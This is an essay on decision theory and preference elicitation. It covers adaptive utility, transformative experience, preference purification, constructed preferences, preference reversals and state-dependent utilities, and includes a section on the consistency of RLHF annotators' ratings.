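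Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as an investment that yields information. People who test-drive a car seem to be making this kind of investment. Houlding also cites a study of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households, in which a model of shoppers who experiment for the sake of later purchases did slightly better than a model of shoppers who always buy what looks best now.

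On this account, a person can be wrong about her utilities much as she can be wrong about the weather. If the banana is worth 0.9 to her, her 0.55 was a reasonable estimate of a number that already existed, and other people's experience could have improved it. But the theory requires comparing the utilities she would have under different values of θ, and her preferences alone don't put them on the same scale. Multiplying all the utilities she would have if she loved bananas by 10 leaves her preferences in that case unchanged, but raises the average for the banana to (9 + 0.2) / 2 = 4.6 and for the apple only to (6 + 0.6) / 2 = 3.3. She would now choose the banana even for a single lunch. Houlding discusses ways to find a common scale, one of which assumes that the best and worst rewards are the same whatever her true preferences are.

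The theory also assumes that her true preferences stay the same while she learns about them. Cyert and DeGroot thought the theory could explain fashions, but Houlding thinks fashions more likely arise because people's true preferences change, not just their beliefs about them.

### Experiences that change the standard

Some experiences may both reveal a person's preferences and change them. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher Paul (2019) imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, but they say you have to become a vampire to understand. You can't know beforehand what it would be like, and the change would alter what you care about. Paul calls an experience with both features transformative. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

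Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people cannot rationally decide whether or not to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. She agrees that they should consult science, friends and relatives, but argues that these can't tell them what parenthood will be like for them. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she describes the result as a hole in the decision model where the value of the experience should go.

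Pettigrew and others propose using probabilities when a utility is unknown. If you don't know how much you will like being a parent, you can treat your future utility as one more uncertain fact and average over the possibilities, as the woman did with the banana. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul's argument, adds that new experiences often resemble familiar ones, so we may know enough to assign the probabilities. For example, someone who has looked after a nephew for a month knows something about parenthood.

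The objection also depends on what utilities are. According to *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, Paul holds the realist view that utilities are psychological states. On the preference-first view, someone with orderly preferences about having children has a utility for it, however little she knows about what it is like. Nothing is therefore missing from the calculation, though a defender of that view can still worry that her preference is ill-informed.

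A change in what a person cares about is harder to deal with. Suppose a woman values life without children at 0.8 and parenthood at 0.5. If she had a child, she would value parenthood at 0.9 and life without children at 0.4. She can know all four numbers and still not know which pair to use in deciding whether to have a child. Having a child would replace her earlier values rather than show that they were mistaken.

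This is a problem for the informed-preference standard too. A fully informed adviser would have to know vividly what life is like both with and without a child. If she could learn this only by having a child, she would have acquired a parent's values in the process. Paul wonders whether becoming a vampire twists people's desires, in which case their enthusiasm would be poor evidence for someone still deciding. Similarly, patients who are glad they had an operation may have discovered that it suited them, or may have come to want what they got, and a satisfaction survey alone can't show which.

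### Removing errors from preferences

Many behavioural economists try to infer what people would want if they reasoned better by taking their actual choices and removing the effects of mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports the idea, calls this preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes several versions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein look for the choices a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices people made when something impaired their ability to process information or carry out their plans.

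Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a numerical method for correcting utilities in cases such as an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, which allows for people giving too much or too little weight to some probabilities and caring more about losses than about gains. The doctor then removes these effects and uses the remaining utilities to choose a treatment.

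Ana was indifferent between her condition and a 0.95 chance of full health. Suppose her other answers suggest that she treats a stated chance of 0.95 as if it were 0.85. The doctor would then calculate that the condition is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85 to her, and send her for the operation.

Infante and colleagues question whether Ana made an error. If the analyst had asked her what chance he had just offered her, she would have said 95 percent. Her choice looks like the result of a false belief only if we assume she was trying to maximise expected utility. She may dislike a small risk of death more than expected utility theory allows.

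Their general objection is that purification assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. Psychologists have found no such agent. Consistent choices depend on mental processes just as inconsistent ones do, and removing the errors is not guaranteed to leave a complete and consistent set of preferences.

They imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit according to which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows that the cake's position doesn't make it any better. But if nothing he knows makes either option better overall, he can follow his inclination to take the more prominent one without making a mistake. Joe may therefore have no hidden preference between cake and fruit that the cafeteria's manager could discover.

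Savage's response to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais raises a similar doubt. Savage at first preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate his own sure-thing principle. He then noticed that both choices could be reduced to whether he would give up $500,000 for 10 chances in 11 of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone else might reflect differently and give up the first preference.

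Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). An analyst could work out how to make Ana's preferences coherent without claiming that some part of her mind already has coherent preferences. This answers the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting preferences to change, just as it didn't determine which of the surgeon's two betting prices was wrong.

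Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Here we can tell what went wrong from the customer's own purpose. They would also let a doctor revise a patient's inconsistent answers to make them consistent, so that a decision can be made, as long as nobody claims that the revised answers are what she really wanted all along. The doctor would then have authority to choose a workable model when he has to act for her, which is much less than authority over her values.

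### What is good for her, whatever she wants

A person's preferences might be bad for them even if they are informed and coherent. Hausman argues that satisfying such preferences doesn't by itself constitute well-being, partly because people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. If he is right, Ana's choices are at best evidence about what is good for her.

John Broome's work lets us express this standard in terms of expected utility. We can ask which of two options is better for Ana, rather than which she prefers. If the answers satisfy the usual axioms, a representation theorem supplies a function for her good, just as it supplies one for her preferences. The right number for her condition would then be the probability of full health at which a gamble between full health and death is exactly as good for her as living with the condition. Ana could get that number wrong. Broome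 preferred to reserve the word "utility" for numbers that represent preferences, so in his terms 0.95 could be Ana's true utility but an inaccurate measure of her good.

The best argument for this standard is that wanting something, even wholeheartedly, doesn't seem to make it good. A person who has grown used to a miserable life may not want a better one. People also look for reasons when they decide what to want, which would be strange if wanting something were enough to make it good.

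But Ana's preferences can differ from her own good without being mistaken. Suppose she would put her condition at 0.85 if she thought only of herself, but puts it at 0.95 because her death would leave her daughter alone. If only her own good counted, she should have the operation. Few people would say she is wrong to consider her daughter. A critic would have to claim that she misjudges what is good overall, and would need to know both how bad the condition is and how much a mother's life matters to a child.

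It is hard to say who would have that expertise. We can compare a surgeon's probabilities with the results of operations, but no result shows that life with the condition was worth 0.85. Patients' reports of their happiness would help only if happiness were all that mattered, and Infante and colleagues note that such reports depend on what people happen to be thinking about. The surgeon knows how much pain the condition causes and how far it limits people, which matter on almost any account of Ana's good. But he has no special knowledge of how much they matter compared with her work, her daughter or a 10 percent risk of death.

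## The view that preferences are formed while they are being elicited

Ana may not have had a utility for her condition before anyone asked, although critics who call her 0.95 mistaken and analysts who defend it usually agree that she did. She had never weighed her condition against a 5 percent chance of death until the analyst came, and her answer may have depended on what came to mind while he adjusted the odds. Psychologists call an attitude formed this way a constructed preference.

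Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990), in *Anomalies*, explained the idea with an old joke about a baseball umpire who said that balls and strikes are nothing until he calls them. A person's values might be like her body temperature, which exists whatever she reports and which she may misjudge, or like the multiplication table, which she knows. If they are instead like the umpire's balls and strikes, neither an analyst nor an algorithm can find them before someone elicits them.

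### Shafer's reading of Savage

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, applies this idea to the foundations of decision theory. Savage meant his postulates as norms, so it seemed not to matter that people often violate them. Shafer replies that Savage's argument depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted. For example, Savage's test of a principle works only if you already have definite preferences.

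Shafer still allows for expected-utility calculations, but he treats them as arguments by analogy, which compare a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. An analyst who advises Ana to decline the original operation is arguing that her position resembles a choice between a sure prize and a draw from an urn with 90 winning balls in 100. The comparison is fairly good, because the hospital has records of similar operations and there are few outcomes. It is weaker for a woman deciding whether to have a child, because no urn obviously matches her chances and she does not know what the outcomes are worth to her. Shafer thinks other arguments are sometimes more convincing.

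The statistician John Pratt answered that people whose decisions conflict with expected utility theory are incoherent, and that looking for another kind of rationality is a waste of time. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* holds that an account of rational belief should distinguish well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones. Coherence alone can't do this, because made-up numbers can also be coherent.

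Shafer's own theory of decision replaces utilities with goals, as Denœux (2019) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. The psychologist Dave Krantz and the economist Howard Kunreuther later proposed a "constructed-choice" model that also starts from goals, but it isn't yet easy to use in place of a utility function. In *goals and plans* (2007), an admirer of Krantz's approach says he gets confused whenever he tries to explain it.

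### The problem of small worlds

Nobody can describe everything that might follow from a decision, so Savage confined his theory to what he called small worlds, which leave most things out. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds. According to Shafer, people construct their small worlds too. The utilities a person gives at one level of description may then conflict with those she gives at a finer one.

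Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, gives the example of Carl, who has inherited enough money for a trip to the Maldives. If he invests it successfully, he can afford to climb Mount Everest instead. If the investment fails, he will stay at home. Suppose Carl gives staying at home a utility of 0, the Maldives 0.6 and Everest 1, and thinks the investment has a 70 percent chance of success. Investing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, which is higher than the 0.6 for the Maldives, so he should invest.

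Carl then remembers that climbers often fail to reach the summit. He still gives Everest a utility of 1 if he reaches the top, but only 0.3 if he doesn't, and bad weather gives him an even chance of failing. The Everest trip is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and investing is worth 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, so he should go to the Maldives.

For Carl's utilities to be stable, the number he gives any outcome *c* must be the average of the finer outcomes it could turn into:

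u(*c*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*c* in *s*)

where *s* runs over the finer states of the world. His original 1 for Everest fails this test. One could say that he just made a mistake and should have said 0.65 from the start. The surgeon's correction of Ana's 0.95 worked like this, since it took her number to be an average over the mild and severe forms of her condition.

Kim replies that Carl can always think of more details. He might think of frostbite, or of needing the money later, and each new detail may change his beliefs or desires. Thinking about failure might even make success matter more to him compared with adventure. A description that covered everything would be too complex for anyone to grasp, so nobody has attitudes to such descriptions. A lack of computing power keeps people from working out the best strategy in chess, but Kim argues that Carl has no complete ranking to work out. Kim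 concludes that people construct beliefs and desires for each decision, guided by a goal and drawing on more stable background attitudes.

This doesn't make every decision arbitrary. If the Maldives had been worth only 0.4 to Carl, he should have invested under either description, even though his utility for Everest would still have changed.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence for construction comes from bets that leave much less to the imagination. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

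| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Safer | 99 percent: win $4 | 1 percent: lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33 percent: win $16 | 67 percent: lose $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. Later, they imagined that they owned each bet and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one, which is called a preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 (73 percent) did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

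Suppose a student prefers the safer of two bets, but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $6. If she would buy as well as sell at those prices, a trader could sell her the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one, and then buy the safer one from her for $3.50. She would have lost $2.50 and have neither bet.

The students in that experiment had no money at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to show that the effect did not matter to economics, expecting it to weaken when people had a reason to think carefully. Among participants paid a flat amount, those who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56 percent of the time. Among participants whose answers affected their earnings, the figure was 70 percent. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher,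 was much rarer in both groups, at 13 percent or less. Random carelessness would not easily produce such a large difference between the two kinds of reversal.

Slovic and others explain it by how each question directs attention. Someone setting a price in dollars tends to start from the amount she could win and adjust too little for the chance of losing. Someone choosing between the bets attends more to the chance of winning. On this explanation, a student might have no ranking of the bets apart from those these two ways of thinking produce.

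### Different questions about health

The same difficulty affects medical utilities. Besides the standard gamble, which gave Ana's 0.95, analysts often use a time trade-off, which asks how many years of full health would be as good as, say, 20 years with the condition. If Ana answers 17, her utility is 17/20 = 0.85. On a rating scale, she marks a point between death at 0 and full health at 100. If she marks 70, her utility is 0.70.

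The standard gamble usually gives the highest numbers and the rating scale the lowest. *Preferences for Health Outcomes* (Leighton Read and colleagues, 1984) reports this order in doctors' answers about life with angina. Ana's treatment would depend on the method used. The original operation has an expected utility of 0.90, so she would decline it under the standard gamble and accept it under the other two methods.

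One stable set of attitudes could produce all three answers, so the differences between them don't prove that she has no settled attitude to her condition. Her answer to a standard gamble depends partly on her attitude to risking her life, and her answer to a time trade-off depends partly on how much she cares about years in the distant future. On a rating scale, she doesn't have to give up anything.

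Stated preferences also change with the wording of the question, which is harder to explain away. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. More people chose surgery when told it had a 90 percent chance of survival than when told it had a 10 percent chance of death. The wording also affected doctors, who can hardly have misunderstood the percentages.

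### When people have values to report

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff doubted that the same account of whether people's preferences exist before elicitation fits every question. His *Value Elicitation* (1991) describes a range of positions. At one end, people have articulated values and already hold an opinion on almost anything an analyst might ask. At the other, they have only basic values, such as wanting to avoid pain or to be fair, and must work out what these imply for a particular question. Between the two, people have stable views on some matters and only partial views on others.

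Fischhoff suggested that people are more likely to have articulated values on matters that are familiar, that affect them personally and that they have heard others discuss. They are also more likely to have them when a choice has few consequences, which are easy to compare, and when the question takes a form they have met before. Ana probably has an articulated preference for full health over her condition, but she has had much less practice comparing her condition with a 5 percent chance of death.

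An analyst who assumes that Ana has an articulated utility when she has only basic values will record an answer she improvised. But if she already knows what she wants and he assumes she has only basic values, his explanations and extra questions may confuse her or talk her out of it.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic placed more weight on construction. He thought people often build preferences on the spot, using whichever considerations and mental shortcuts the task brings out. They already have some preferences to build on, since nearly everyone who prices the bets would rather win $16 than $4. Construction mainly affects how people trade one thing they care about against another, such as a larger prize against a better chance of winning, and utilities represent these trade-offs as numbers.

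### The case for preferences that people discover

Plott later offered a different interpretation of results like his own. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. On this view, people answer an unfamiliar question impulsively at first, and their answers later come closer to what they want.

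Some experiments suggest that preferences become more consistent with experience. James Cox and David Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had participants price bets in repeated auctions. After five rounds, their prices generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer ran mostly in one direction. Experience outside the laboratory seems to help too. John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports memorabilia show one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and let them swap it for the other. If preferences don't depend on which souvenir someone receives, about half should swap. About 45 percent of professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors.

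Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2007), in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, treat inconsistent answers as errors in measuring a true utility function. They recruited 24 people for five sessions on different days, and paid each of them according to one randomly chosen answer. The participants chose between the two lotteries in each of 28 pairs, on three occasions. They also valued every lottery in three ways, by bidding to buy it, by naming a selling price and by stating the amount of money they found equally good. The researchers assumed that everyone maximises expected utility and has a utility for money of the form

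u(*x*) = (*x*/40)^*r*

where *x* is an amount up to £40 and *r* captures the person's attitude to risk. If *r* is 0.5, an even chance of £40 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 and is worth £10 for certain, since √(10/40) = 0.5. If someone with that utility function bids only £7, the model attributes the missing £3 to noise, which varies from answer to answer, and bias, which shifts her bids systematically.

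Hey and colleagues found that choices were the least noisy responses and that bids were the noisiest and usually too low. Once they allowed for these errors, they could not reject the hypothesis that a person's choices and valuations came from the same utility function. On this account, preference reversals are mostly mistakes in pricing. They recommend asking people to choose, even though a single choice gives less information than a price.

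But their model assumes that a true utility function exists, which people who think preferences are formed during elicitation doubt. The model shows that such a function can fit the data, and finding no difference in a small experiment is weak evidence that there is none.

Practice can also create consistency. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people moved their bids towards the market prices they had just seen. A bidder who settles on a price this way may have copied it from other people rather than discovered what the bet is worth to her.

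In "Coherent Arbitrariness", Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then state the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students in the top fifth by digits offered 56 dollars on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered 16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a simpler device. They seem to have had a ranking of the products, but the prices they gave depended on an irrelevant number. An analyst who checked only for consistency would have missed the number's effect.

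### Annotators who train language models

The dispute matters to companies that train language models on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare or score a model's answers. A second program learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the program predicts they will rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that developers have worked hard on combining the ratings without asking whether the ratings express preferences at all.

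They divide responses into four kinds and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM, a public collection of such ratings. In each case, one annotator had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One annotator's scores for the same answer, out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
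| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though possibly an unsettled one | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

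The last column is weak evidence about annotators in general, because the team chose cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so stable preferences had almost no chance of appearing. The team also classified the cases partly by their content. It counted the scores for "Hello" as non-attitudes because it saw no plausible basis for a preference about a greeting. That's reasonable, but an annotator who gave 10 to one greeting may have been bored or have misread the scale.

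Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. An annotator with a genuine preference should give similar ratings at different times, under different wordings and in different orders, and should take a consistent position on related items. The tests can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. If one annotator understands "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, both may be consistent while answering different questions.

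They tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a collection of prompts that 100 annotators rated for harmfulness. For three pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent, 71 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

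The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the other half did. Random errors would tend to cancel out in a large enough group, but this difference would not. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. So developers who treat all ratings alike may get a more permissive model than they would from the more consistent annotators.

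The steadier annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who rates almost everything at 100 will look very consistent because her ratings can hardly vary, which could partly explain the link between consistency and high ratings. Removing inconsistent annotators would then favour severe annotators rather than thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model. They also found that annotators' backgrounds and personal traits were poor predictors of who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting different people.

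### What inconsistency shows

Inconsistent answers are compatible with a real but weak preference. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B on 75 percent of occasions, depending on what she happens to notice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. If she judges the pair twice, independently, her chance of agreeing with herself is

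0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

An annotator who answers by tossing a coin will give the same answer twice half the time. If she instead chose A on only 60 percent of occasions, she would do so 52 percent of the time, which is almost impossible to tell from coin tossing without a great many repetitions. One contradictory pair of answers therefore can't show that she has no preference.

Preferences can also be definite in some respects and vague in others. Ana would rather have full health than her condition, and her condition than death, however an analyst asks. But her utility for her condition might be no more precise than "somewhere between 0.70 and 0.95". That is precise enough for her to accept the improved operation, because its expected utility of 0.97 is above the whole range. The original operation's expected utility of 0.90 falls within the range, so she has no settled preference about it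 for anyone to discover.

Systematic patterns such as preference reversals are better evidence of construction than mere inconsistency, because they show that the question shifts answers in a predictable direction. But they don't settle whether a true preference lies behind the distorted answers. To show that one does, a defender of true preferences needs a reason to trust one elicitation method over the others, such as answers that converge as people gain experience and don't depend on which experiences they had. The evidence for true preferences is strongest for familiar goods and weakest for the rare, serious choices in which people most often need an analyst.

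### Good elicitation without a hidden answer

If Ana has no prior utility for her condition, an analyst can't judge his method by how closely it recovers one. Accuracy still matters for the attitudes she does have, and a method that ranked her condition above full health would be bad on anyone's view. Where she has no prior attitude, the analyst is helping her form a preference, and has to consider whether he is doing that well.

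He could start by asking the question in several ways. If the standard gamble gives 0.95 and the time trade-off gives 0.85, he should show Ana both answers and ask what she was thinking each time, rather than average them without telling her. She might realise that the word "death" had frightened her more than the 5 percent chance of it did, or that she had forgotten how much she wants to see her daughter grow up. He should describe the operation by both its chance of survival and its chance of death, since either figure alone may sway her. It also makes sense to ask again a few days later.

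None of this would remove the analyst's influence. A different but equally careful conversation might have led Ana to 0.88 instead of 0.92, and the two answers would imply different choices about the original operation. The analyst can then tell her that the decision is close and that reasonable reflection could go either way. This is more honest than presenting a corrected number as what she wanted all along, as preference purification would.

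Decision theorists can also give a reason for taking this trouble. A standard result is that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision if the person uses it properly. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the theory of rational choice to people who refine their values, and proves a corresponding theorem for that process. But the analyst still has to know whether he is helping Ana refine her values or pushing her towards new ones. Her later judgement is some evidence, especially if she can explain her answer and stands by it after hearing the best case against it. This evidence is not conclusive, because people can come to endorse a preference that someone has talked them into.

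If the method helps to produce the preference, the person who chooses the method has some power over the decision, even if he never states an opinion. A surgeon who prefers to operate could choose the time trade-off, get 0.85 and sincerely report that Ana wants surgery. A company whose system changes what users want could likewise point to their satisfied answers. Ana can limit the power this gives others if the analyst tells her which questions he used and how much the answer depended on them, and lets her change her mind before the operation.

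## Whether choices reveal a person's utilities and probabilities

Suppose Ana's preferences are completely settled, so that she gives the same answers however an analyst words the questions. An observer who knew all her past and future choices would know all her preferences. But he still couldn't work out how likely she thinks anything is without assuming something about her utilities that her choices can't confirm.

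### The same choices from different beliefs

An analyst offers Ana a choice between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if it stays dry, and she is indifferent. He can conclude that she gives rain a probability of 1/2 only if he assumes that the prize is worth the same to her in either weather. If she thinks that rain has a probability of 2/3, and the prize has a utility of 1 for her on a dry day but only 1/2 on a wet one, she will also be indifferent, because the bet on rain has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and the bet on dry weather has 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

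The same trick works for any set of choices. For each state of the world *s*, pick a positive number k(*s*), multiply the state's probability by k(*s*), and divide every utility in that state by k(*s*). Each product of a probability and a utility stays as it was. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their total, *K*. If *a*(*s*) is what option *a* yields in state *s*, the new functions are

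p′(*s*) = k(*s*) × p(*s*) / *K*

u′(*a*(*s*), *s*) = u(*a*(*s*), *s*) / k(*s*)

and the new expected utility of *a* is

Σ p′(*s*) × u′(*a*(*s*), *s*) = (1/*K*) × Σ p(*s*) × u(*a*(*s*), *s*)

Every option's expected utility has changed by the same factor, so the ranking is the same. In the rain example, k is 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, and *K* is 1.5. Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that any other probability function that treats the same states as possible will fit the person's choices equally well when paired with some set of utilities.

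Economists call a utility state-dependent if the same prize is worth more in some states than in others. Many pairs of probability and utility functions can fit the same choices, and Savage got a unique probability function only by choosing the pair in which each prize has the same utility in every state. His fourth postulate, that the choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize, can't justify this. Ana would violate the postulate if she bet on one event to win money and on another to win a picnic, which rain spoils. But if rain halved the value of everything she could win, her bets wouldn't violate it, even though her utility would be state-dependent.

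Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the difficulty with two currencies in "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990). In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen next week. A trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 150. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states concludes that she gives each rate a probability of 1/2. But she must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen at the first rate and 150 yen at the second. A second analyst, who assumes that each yen is worth the same to her in both states, gets 100*p* = 150(1 − *p*) and concludes that she gives the first rate a probability of 0.6. The analysts infer different probabilities from the same preferences, though both follow Savage's procedure.

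Zynda's rival function might only represent the same belief on a different scale. But the analysts' 1/2 and 0.6 are on the same scale, so a mentalist will say that at most one of them describes the trader's confidence.

### When the difference matters

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in an exchange of letters. Savage admitted that it was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas adapts the example from their letters to a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must give his recovery a probability of 0.90, because a 0.90 chance of losing 10,000 dollars balances a 0.10 chance of gaining 90,000.

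But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If each dollar were then worth twice as much to her, the same indifference would imply a probability of about 0.82 that he recovers. If it were worth 81 times as much, the probability would be 0.10. A surgeon's bonus distorted her answers to the urn question in the same way.

An insurer can use any of these pairs to predict what cover she will buy, since they all imply the same choices about insurance. But predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires knowing what she believes.

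Tsakas proposes finding her belief through a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband joins a trial that gives him a new drug or a placebo with equal probability, and nobody tells his wife which he received. An analyst offers her bets on which it was. Some of the bets count only if he recovers, and the others count only if he doesn't. Once she knows how he is, money should be worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so these bets reveal her probabilities in the ordinary way. Suppose she gives the drug a probability of 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. She knows that its overall probability is 0.50, so her probability *r* that he will recover satisfies

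0.80*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*) = 0.50

which gives *r* = 0.25. The probability that he both had the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Since the placebo has a probability of 0.50, her probability that he recovers if he had the placebo is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. This is also what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial, provided that she expects the placebo to make no difference.

The analyst no longer has to assume that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers, only that, once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care how he was treated. The second assumption is much easier to believe, although it would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects, and the analyst still can't prove it from her choices.

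Adding axioms can force a unique answer without showing that it is the right one. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two axiom systems for state-dependent preferences. The first doesn't guarantee a unique result because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. The second does, but its probabilities may disagree with those from a classic theorem in Savage's tradition, even for someone whose preferences are the same in every state.

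### Measuring utility when the probability is unknown

An analyst who wants only Ana's utilities can sometimes avoid asking about her beliefs. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) describes one way to do this, the trade-off method.

Suppose the analyst wants to know how Ana values different lengths of life. He describes two treatment plans whose results depend on whether a certain operation succeeds. The first gives her some number of years if it succeeds and immediate death if it fails. The second gives her 4 years if it succeeds and 1 year if it fails. He adjusts the number in the first plan until she is indifferent, which happens at 9 years. If *p* is her probability of success, which he doesn't know, then

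*p* × u(9) + (1 − *p*) × u(0) = *p* × u(4) + (1 − *p*) × u(1)

and therefore

*p* × [u(9) − u(4)] = (1 − *p*) × [u(1) − u(0)]

He then raises the 4 years in the second plan to 9 and asks how many years the first plan must now offer. If she says 16, the same steps give

*p* × [u(16) − u(9)] = (1 − *p*) × [u(1) − u(0)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing by *p* gives u(16) − u(9) = u(9) − u(4). If she answers 25 to the next question, u(25) − u(16) is the same size. Setting the utility of 4 years at 0 and of 25 years at 1 then gives 9 years a utility of 1/3 and 16 years a utility of 2/3. She values the five years from 4 to 9 as much as the nine years from 16 to 25.

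The method requires that *p* be greater than zero and stay the same from one question to the next. Ana doesn't have to be able to state it as a number. If the analyst tells her that the operation will "probably" succeed, he needn't know what "probably" means to her, as long as she gives it the same weight each time. Any distortion in how she weighs the probability also cancels, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how far she misjudges a 0.95 chance, as a doctor who tries to purify her preferences must. However, the analyst usually has to ask more questions, and the gambles are harder to think about than a standard gamble.

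Wakker and Deneffe tried the trade-off method on money and on years of life. People were more averse to risking years than to risking money, but the method found similarly curved utilities for both. The extra caution therefore seemed to come from larger departures from expected utility theory, not from how people valued additional years. Such departures might also explain some of the caution behind Ana's 0.95.

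The method also works if her utilities are state-dependent. Each left-hand side compares lengths of life after a successful operation, so the result is her utility for years in that state, whatever a year is worth to her in the other. But to calculate *p*, the analyst has to compare a utility gap in one state with a utility gap in the other. Suppose the gap between 4 and 9 years equals the gap between 0 and 1 year if years are worth the same in both states. Then *p* is 1/2. If years after a failed operation are worth only half as much to her, *p* is 1/3. So the analyst can learn the shape of her utilities without knowing her beliefs, but can't then infer her beliefs without assuming how her utilities compare across the two states.

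### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Often nobody can ask the decision maker carefully designed questions, and a program has only a record of what they did. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions maximize a reward that its designers specified. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and tries to infer the reward.

The program takes as input a description of the situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action will lead from one situation to another. A reward function gives each situation a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest version of the program treats the person's policy as the best possible one and keeps every reward function under which no other policy would have a higher expected total reward.

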